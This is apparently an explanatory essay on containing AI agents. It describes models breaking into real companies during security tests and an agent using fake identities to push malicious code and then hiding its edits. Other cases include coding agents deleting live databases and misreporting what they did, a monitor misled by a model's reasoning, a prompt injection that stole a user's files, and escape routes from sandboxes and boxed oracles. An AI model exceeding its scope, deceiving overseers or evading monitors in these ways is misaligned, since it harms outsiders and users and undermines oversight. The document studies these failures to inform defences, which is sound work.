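Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. In replays from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence. Telling it bluntly that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated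 way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 misjudged whether it had permission to access the company's system. It had already accepted that the company was real, so further proof of that made no difference. The model interacted with the system in about 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when a notice on the system forbade access, and most of the remaining contact was only reading. It fell to zero when the operator gave a firm instruction.

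The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck. When researchers replayed the moment at which it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases. It may have had many chances to stop, so it might eventually have stopped more often than this figure suggests. In another experiment, where the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

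These results justify the harsher verdict on Mythos 5, whose behaviour barely changed in response to anything short of an outright statement. For the other models, better instructions or a working exit might have prevented much of the harm. The replays also have weaknesses. They begin partway through a record that may already contain misconduct, another AI model often simulates the computer's responses, and AI graders classify most of the results.

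Anthropic did not find a single cause in training, but it now considers one training decision a mistake. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 on some deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Staff found a version trained without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Later experiments suggested that training on such tasks reduces biased reasoning.

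Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts and permission to question its staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. A separate review of how far AI speeds up the company's research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows one difficulty with such reviews. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

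### The failure rate

The July review found six runs that led to a break-in:

141,006 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500

That is one run in about 23,500. At the same rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43.

The estimate is rough. Four of the six runs used the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they were not independent. Counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of one in about 47,000. Even if all six runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be wide, from about 16 to 93 per million. The search also missed some transcripts, which is why it did not find the January case.

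The choice of denominator matters even more. Dividing the seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in the later scan would give a rate of about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. If only some of the 141,006 runs had a live connection, the rate among those would be higher than one in 23,500.

Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary tests, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke misconduct. Still, the result suggests that the original rate was low mainly because an open connection, a failing task and a tempting target rarely occurred together, and much less because the models held back.

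Even a rate this low matters to a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests. If each run independently had a one in 23,500 chance of a break-in, 100,000 runs would produce about four break-ins on average, with roughly a 99% chance of at least one. Nobody can read that many transcripts in full, and a single configuration error can affect every run that uses the same environment.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

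Other developers had the same problem with Irregular's environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had mistaken a real website for its fictional target, again because the names matched. The model got into the site through a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate it. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July.

Meta's case became public soon afterwards. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model breached another company and changed that company's internal systems, according to Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and confirmed that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Irregular said the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic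 had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in public code repositories. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Google's confirmation came about seven weeks later, after a Wall Street Journal report.

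Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's claims that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that it caused no damage, and that its behaviour was not misalignment. The last claim deserves caution because Anthropic first gave a similar account of its own models, then changed its mind after weeks of experiments. One of the models it later criticised had, like Gemini, stopped.

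These incidents were a common-cause failure, because four competing developers had hired the same specialist and its mistakes exposed outsiders to all of their models. METR, which also tests models for developers, said it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties after an initial scan of its own evaluations (METR, 2026).

### Deliberate access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

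In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind.

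AISI counted ten runs in 122, or about one in 12, which is roughly 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's July review. The counts are not equivalent, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins while AISI included failed attempts. Most of AISI's cases also came from one sustained line of activity. Even so, the gap is what one would expect if an open connection is the main condition for this kind of harm.

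On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI was not monitoring the test itself, and thinks that doing so could have caught the behaviour sooner. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, which kept the agents away from AISI's other systems but did not protect people on the internet.

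According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the agents' behavior, because they sometimes misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

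### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

After the incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It applies the same practices to its own tests.

| Practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online |
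| Confirm that the task is solvable | Models looked elsewhere when they could not reach or solve their targets |
| State the scope, and phrase limits as instructions | The prompt made a false claim about the internet and did not restrict the search |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope | No live monitor ended the runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours in all, when the models turned to real systems |

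Verifying that the sandbox is sealed matters most, because a sealed sandbox would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, however reckless the models were. The sandbox should be able to connect only to the service that runs the model. Partners should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This may reveal unknown flaws, but others may remain, as OpenAI's breakout showed.

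Irregular's remedy was to recheck before each run that its fictional names did not match real ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your evaluation's fake names should be unclaimable*, points out that this would not have prevented the PyPI incident. The package name in that exercise was not taken, so it would have passed the check, and the model could then have registered it. For web addresses, a simple solution is to use endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register addresses with them.

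Checking that a task is solvable removes one reason for a model to look outside the sandbox, but a solvable task can still break while the model is working on it. The research model lost its machine after a day, and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. The replay in which the research model always gave up suggests that giving a model a reliable way to quit is at least as important as checking that the task is solvable.

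Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the second sentence is false, and a model that relies on it has reason to treat every real website as part of a simulation. The first is a valid instruction whether or not the connection is open, but it does not block access, and a model may follow it less reliably over a long task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Its session on the day of the PyPI attack ran to nearly 1,900 actions.

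The same biased reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors performed well on the records of the Hugging Face attack, but in that case the agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing.

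Another Anthropic monitor, which checks actions before they happen, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic has since built a monitor specifically to detect and block escape attempts, and reports that it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. Anthropic already knew what behaviour to look for when it built this monitor, as OpenAI did when it improved its own.

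### The cost of sealing the test

Sealing a sandbox off from the internet protects outsiders during a test but can lead developers to underestimate the model. Real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and use online services. A model that cannot do these things may fail at an attack it could otherwise complete, and its developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

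A simulated internet restores some of the realism, but models may recognise it as fake. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, far less often than Mythos 5. They took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test does not show what they would do on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

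Both organisations may still allow live internet access in tests. AISI is building finer network controls for these exercises, and its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. Anthropic uses a sealed sandbox by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company will first work out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

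## Permission limits on working AI agents, and what can be proved about them

Developers can test an AI agent in isolation, but a working agent needs access to people's real accounts and devices to edit their files, send their email and run their code. Its designers therefore have to decide which actions to allow. They can write the limits into its instructions, ask a person to approve each action, or have software enforce a fixed list of permissions.

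### Instructing the agent

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from a user's description. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

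When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after its queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025). This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can give a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

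Replit used a single database for both the application's development and its live customer records. The agent needed permission to change data to build the application, so it could also change the live records. The code freeze existed only as text in the conversation. "There is no way to enforce a code freeze," Lemkin wrote, and reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, the agent can no longer modify the live database directly. It can still affect it indirectly, because the live database has to change as the application develops. When the user publishes an update, Replit applies to the live database any structural changes the agent made to the development one, such as deleting a table. The user can test the update on a temporary copy first. Someone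 who publishes without checking could still lose live data, but the agent's mistake can no longer cause this unless a person decides to publish the update.

An instruction can also drop out of the agent's working text. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop. In a message that Willison quotes, Yue explained that the instruction had worked on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a shorter version that fits the model's limits. The shorter version left out her instruction. With read-only access, the agent could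 not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

### Asking a person to approve each action

An approval prompt is an enforced limit, but how much it protects depends on whether the person approving reads the request.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before editing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless, and users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

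An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

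The human check would also have added little to the automated one. The automated check missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of those, about 5%. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people had caught the missed commands at their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. The two checks apparently tended to miss the same commands, so they were not independent.

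The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so owners of real systems may be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support making its automated check the default. Still, Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the study's findings. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. About half of command-line users had created standing permissions, many of them very broad, such as a rule allowing any Python program.

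Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. This could catch an agent that gradually goes astray, but it would be too late to stop a single command that deletes a database.

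### Replacing the person with another model

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to review any agent action that simpler rules have not already allowed. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead it to approve a dangerous action. Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one of the company's monitors in this way.

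In an early test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

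Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting live data, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm, so auto mode's check may not account for the whole difference.

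In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most actions run inside a sandbox without review, and a separate agent reviews those that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox, for instance by adding a specific folder where the agent may write, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

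### Least privilege

A permission list can also stop an action without any assessment of whether the action is wise. Security engineers try to give each program only the permissions its task requires, a rule called least privilege or least authority. *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* illustrates the rule with a parcel delivery. A sender who hands the courier the parcel, instead of a house key, risks losing only that parcel and not everything in the house.

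In April 2026, an access token with more authority than it needed let a coding agent delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command during a routine task in a test copy of the service. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had run into a problem with its credentials, searched for another token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that token to manage web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, had also given it authority to delete stored data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

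PocketOS had a separate development environment, which Lemkin's application had lacked, but the token gave the agent access outside it. A token limited to web addresses would have made the deletion impossible. Storing all the backups separately from the live data would have limited the loss, because one command could not have destroyed both.

Enforced limits also work when the user gives the bad instruction. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those attempts. A reviewer that checks whether the user wanted an action would have found little wrong, because the request came from the user. Blocking access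 to the credentials or to the server would have stopped the theft.

### Current practice in coding agents

Coding agents increasingly run in sandboxes that enforce such limits. The sandbox described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* lets Claude Code change files only in its current working folder. Network traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved destinations. Without the network limit, the agent could send private files to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could change system files in ways that give it network access.

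In the web version, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials for the code-hosting service outside the sandbox. The agent sends its changes to another proxy, which checks that they are going to the permitted branch of the project before adding the real credential. The agent cannot change this check, just as a trader cannot change a broker's pre-trade checks.

Other products have similar defaults. Zed, a code editor, prevents its agent's command line from making network requests or writing outside the project. OpenAI runs Codex internally with a list of permitted destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains that Cursor's sandbox also protects certain files inside the project, including the agent's own settings and scripts that other software may run automatically. If the agent could change such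 a script, it might get its commands to run later, outside the sandbox.

Sandboxes reduce how often agents need a person's approval. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, and Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures measure interruptions, not harm, but they also matter for safety because people who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully.

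### What tight limits cost

Tight limits can also make an agent less useful. Many ordinary commands, including those that build or test a program, need unexpected permissions, so a simple sandbox blocks legitimate work. Betts and colleagues found that agents kept repeating a blocked command without asking for more access. After Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible, the agents recovered more easily and did better on the company's internal tests, though it has not published the scores.

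The limits also need maintenance. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because users must configure each new capability and some tasks need access that breaks the isolation. Anthropic initially ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It therefore moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept only code execution inside. The isolation also made the agent harder to oversee, because companies' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

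Users who find a limit inconvenient may remove it. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds the separation "a little annoying" during rapid development. Another suggests connecting the live application to the development database, which would recreate the arrangement under which Lemkin lost his data.

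There is less evidence on how limits affect the amount of finished work. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than other users, but these users chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway. The comparison is also with manual approval, not with an agent that has no limits.

### Proving that a layer enforces its policy

Tests of a permission layer, like tests of a model, can cover only a sample of what an agent might do. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how to prove that a layer enforces its policy for every sequence of actions an AI model could request.

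The layer is the agent's runtime, which connects the model to its tools. It accepts only a few fixed types of action, such as reading a named file or calling a named tool. For each request, the layer either produces an effect outside, called a boundary event, or rejects the request and produces none. A policy defines which events are permitted. In Moon and Varshney's notation, the policy is a condition:

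Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here, s is the state of the system before a step, a is the action the model requests, e is the resulting event and s′ is the state afterwards. The condition is true if the policy permits that step.

The proof assumes nothing about how the model chooses its actions. Moon and Varshney represent the model as a procedure with no contents, which may return any value that fits the list of action types. Programmers who verify software call this a "havoc" assumption. It covers a helpful model, a confused one and one trying to cause harm, because all of them must choose from the same types.

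The theorem uses two descriptions of the layer. The abstract one states the safety rules, and the concrete one describes how the layer operates in more detail. There are two main assumptions:

1. The abstract version obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The concrete version follows the abstract one. They start in matching states, and every concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action and a corresponding event. Whenever the abstract step obeys its policy, the concrete step obeys its own.

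The proof shows that every run of the concrete version has a corresponding abstract run with exactly the same actions. The two starting states match. The first concrete step has a matching abstract step, which leads to another pair of matching states, so the second step has a match too, and so on. By the first assumption, every step of the abstract run obeys the policy, and by the second, so does every step of the concrete run.

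To apply this result to a working agent, Moon and Varshney need a further condition, which they call effect exclusivity. Every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the layer and appear in the description as an event. This corresponds to Anderson's requirement that a check is always invoked. The theorem does not establish that effect exclusivity holds, so engineers have to ensure it when they build the system.

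### What Moon and Varshney built and measured

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. The policy lets the agent read files only in a chosen workspace, call only listed tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny also translates the verified program into Python so that it can run. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden requests, the Python program recorded only permitted events. They know of no earlier proof of this kind for an agent framework.

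AI models did much of the proof work in an automated process, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploring the code and Claude Opus 4.7 writing the descriptions and proofs. Dafny checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. But a valid proof is useless if the rule it proves is empty or just restates what the code already does. To prevent this, the step that wrote the safety rule could use the list of actions and a template, but not the code.

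Each result also had to pass three checks before the final proof attempt. Dafny had to be able to read it, and two altered versions of the proof had to fail, one with its essential content removed and one with a deliberate mistake. A rule that accepted either version would be too weak to distinguish a sound layer from a faulty one.

Moon and Varshney ran the process four times, on two agents, and every proof succeeded. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Runs in which the rule-writing step had access to the code used 25% to 56% more tokens.

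Those runs also revealed a weakness in the checks. The template did not fit the second agent, which searched documents before answering. When the model could see the code, it left the relevant record empty because of this mismatch. The safety rule was then true only because the record contained nothing that could violate it. All three checks passed, although the rule protected nothing. Moon and Varshney propose another check to make sure that the records a rule refers to can contain something.

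The demonstration is small, since PocketFlow's layer has only four types of action and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on larger frameworks with dozens of types. They also measured the effort needed to produce a proof but not how useful an agent remains behind the layer.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices. It is allowed to read files in one folder and to email the accountant, the warehouse and the company's main supplier. The only actions it can request are reading a file, sending a message to an address, and stopping. The permission layer applies fixed rules to every request.

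| The agent's request | What the layer does |
|---|---|
| Read a file in the invoice folder | Returns the file |
| Read any other file | Rejects the request |
| Write to an address on the list | Sends the message |
| Write to any other address | Rejects the request |
| Stop | Ends the session |

The proof that the agent never writes elsewhere uses induction, which shows that a statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it. Let S(n) be the following statement about the system after n steps:

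*The list contains exactly the three original addresses, and every message so far has gone to one of them.*

**Start.** Before the first step, the list is as the company set it, and the agent has sent no messages. S(0) is therefore true.

**Each further step.** Assume that S(n) is true and the agent makes any request. The table covers every possible request, and none of the five responses changes the list. Only one response sends a message, and only to an address on the list, which by S(n) is one of the original three. So S(n + 1) is true whatever the agent requests.

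S(n) therefore holds for every number of steps n. The same method shows that the agent never reads a file outside the folder.

The proof needs the part of S(n) about the list. Suppose the company adds a fourth type of action that lets the agent update its contacts. The agent could then add a new address at step 5 and write to it at step 6. The layer would still check every message against the list, but the induction would fail because a step could now change the list. Dafny would reject the proof, so the company would discover the problem before using the system.

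### What the proof leaves open

The agent can still send something harmful to a permitted address. It could give the accountant a false bank account number, or send the supplier a competing supplier's invoice. The company could prevent the second mistake by limiting which files may go to which address, since that rule depends only on facts the layer can check. The company has no comparable rule for false statements. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because judging these requires interpreting what a message means.

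Claude Cowork's list of permitted network addresses had a flaw that let an attacker steal a user's files. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential. Anthropic concluded that putting an address on a list permits everything an agent can do there.

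A second gap is that the description can omit some effects. In the invoice example, the folder might contain a shortcut to a file somewhere else. If the layer checks only the shortcut's location, the agent can read the other file even though the proof is valid. Cowork's designers had to make their software follow such shortcuts before checking the location. In a related problem, which Anthropic has fixed, a project's settings in Claude Code could run a command before the user had agreed to trust the project. A proof about what happens after the user agrees would not have covered that command.

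The choice of action types can create a much larger omission. If the invoice agent could also run any command on the computer, it could send an email that way without using the layer's "write" action. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that with such a general action, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that action. Many coding agents depend on the command line, and OpenAI's agents needed to run their own code to attempt ExploitGym. The method therefore suits an agent with a narrow job, such as handling invoices, better than one that must be able to write and run any program.

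Finally, the layer relies on software and hardware that the proof assumes work correctly, including the operating system, the processor and Dafny itself. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let programs gain extra privileges. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* also warns that some sandboxes run the agent without isolation, and without telling the user, when the system lacks a feature they need.

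Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified layer inside an ordinary sandbox. Anthropic's experience supports using proofs for the layer that a company writes itself, because its standard isolation software held up while its own additions failed. But standard software is not always enough. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. A more capable model would not weaken the proof, which covers every action a model could request through the layer, but it might be better at finding flaws in the software underneath.

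## Could a boundary hold a system more capable than its builders?

Moon and Varshney's proof holds no matter how capable the model is, because it covers every request the model could make. But it applies only to a small layer with a few types of action, and it leaves out the software beneath that layer and the people who read the model's output. A much more capable system might exploit either.

Philosophers and computer scientists were discussing this problem well before today's agents existed. They mostly had in mind a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists four ways he considered to limit what such a system could do. Its builders could seal it in (usually called "boxing"), make it depend on rewards that they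 control, run it on weak hardware or poor data, or set tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous.

### An AI that only answers questions

A perfectly sealed superintelligence would be useless. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a compromise, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. A hospital might ask it which of ten compounds is most likely to cure an infection and have its own researchers test the answer. The oracle would have no laboratory, bank account or network connection. Armstrong and his co-authors considered this design because controlling a superintelligence in general had proved harder than expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

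The oracle could talk someone into letting it out. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the AI in five conversations with volunteer gatekeepers and persuaded three of them to release him. *AI-box experiment* reports stakes of up to $5,000 for the last three games, two of which he lost. The games are weak evidence, because the players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. They also pitted one person against another, so they don't show how persuasive a superhuman system would be, or how a trained team would do if several members had to agree to a release.

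### Requirements for a test container

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy treated boxing as an engineering task. They wanted to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, before anyone knew what it could do or what its goals were.

The main example is a system trained only to get a high score in the video game Super Mario. It explores the game thoroughly and finds a bug that lets it run its own code, as human players have done. It sets its score to the largest number the game can store, about 2.1 billion. Then it looks for flaws in the computer running the game, because a higher score may be possible there. The system ends up loose on a server, though escape was never its goal. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face for a similar reason, to learn how to trick the program that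 scored them.

Babcock and his co-authors set six requirements for a container.

| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | The system communicates through radio interference or reads deleted files left on a disk |
| Trustworthy records | The system alters the logs that developers use to study it |
| Reliable checks | The system finds and removes its own tripwires |
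| Reproducible runs | Developers cannot repeat a fault to find its cause |
| Secure reset | The system changes the software built into the hardware, and the change survives the test |
| Isolation between tests | Systems in separate experiments exchange information |

No software available in 2016 met all six, but Babcock and colleagues thought engineers could come close by layering existing tools and adding some new ones. Intrusion detectors would sit in the outer layers, where the system could not easily find them. If the system broke through an inner layer, the developers could shut it down before it got through the next.

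A decade later, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through the package server, and agents at the UK AI Security Institute reused accounts that earlier agents had left online. Resetting a test machine does not erase what a system has left on the internet, so a reset is secure only if the container has no unintended channels.

Babcock and colleagues also point out that testing is the main way to learn whether a system is dangerous, but the test itself may be dangerous. Developers therefore can't measure a system's abilities first and then build a container to match. The container has to hold a system that turns out to be much more intelligent than they expected.

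### Gaps the builders cannot imagine

The most common objection to boxing is that builders can only close the gaps they think of. Babcock and colleagues list some unusual escape routes. A program can flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring bits, a technique called RowHammer. An AI might also calculate a number that triggers a bug in its own code and gives it more control over the machine. Security researchers know about these routes, but a more capable system might find others.

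Recent experience supports the objection. By late May 2026, OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet through unknown flaws in the package server, their "only permitted network egress" (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who set one of OpenAI's hacking models against an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the tester concluded off-the-shelf virtual machines cannot contain such agents. Even a harmless feature like a display gave the model more to attack.

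Builders do not have to list every gap, however, if they remove the parts where gaps occur. For example, removing a computer's network hardware also removes any flaws in that hardware. Anderson wanted small mechanisms partly for this reason, and the objection counts most against large, feature-rich sandboxes. Air-gapping removes many such parts at once. Babcock and colleagues warn that staff may reconnect a machine to get around a technical problem, and that a computer emits radio signals, which a system could control by varying its calculations. But those signals matter only if something outside receives and acts on them, and the operators can search for receivers.

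*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) predicted that ordinary security tools would substantially reduce the risk of escape, but noted that almost nobody had yet studied how to stop an AI from hacking its way onto the internet. Good engineering can make escapes much rarer, but no test can rule out a route that nobody has thought of.

### Answers have effects too

Suppose the box has no gaps, and the oracle gives a hospital the formula for a drug to treat an infection. The hospital makes the drug, which cures the infection but causes heart failure five years later. The oracle has done harm without escaping, because people carried out its plan. Ignoring its answer would have prevented the harm, but then the oracle would have been of no use to them.

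Roman Yampolskiy, one of Babcock's co-authors, suggested limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers, or to a few multiple-choice questions. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 20 answers can pick out one drug from a list of about a million (2²⁰), but people must write the list. The AI can still choose badly, but it cannot add a compound to the list. The hospital gives up much of the benefit, because it also wanted drugs that nobody had considered.

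Another approach is to ask only for answers that are easier to check than to find. Mathematical proofs are the best case, because a program such as Dafny can check them. A drug is harder to check, since trials can miss a slow or rare side effect. Economic policy advice is harder still, because the only full test is to follow it. An oracle is therefore safest when its users can check its answers, but they are likely to want a superintelligence's help with many questions whose answers they cannot check.

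The form of an answer can also be dangerous. An image might contain a hidden message or exploit a flaw in the program that displays it. Babcock and colleagues think that an untrusted AI above a certain level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations, and that above a still higher level, people should be careful even with its log files.

This objection is the hardest to answer with engineering, because a boundary controls where an answer goes and how long it is, but not whether it is good advice.

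### Pressure to widen the openings

Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures by the burden they impose. A light measure adds about as much overhead as using a software library, a medium one noticeably slows the system or its development, and a heavy one severely limits the system's usefulness. A yes-or-no oracle needs heavy containment. They thought competitive projects would find most earlier proposals too burdensome. In their view, the AI research of 2016 neither needed nor was likely to adopt more than light measures, but they expected those measures to be inadequate for systems that could improve themselves.

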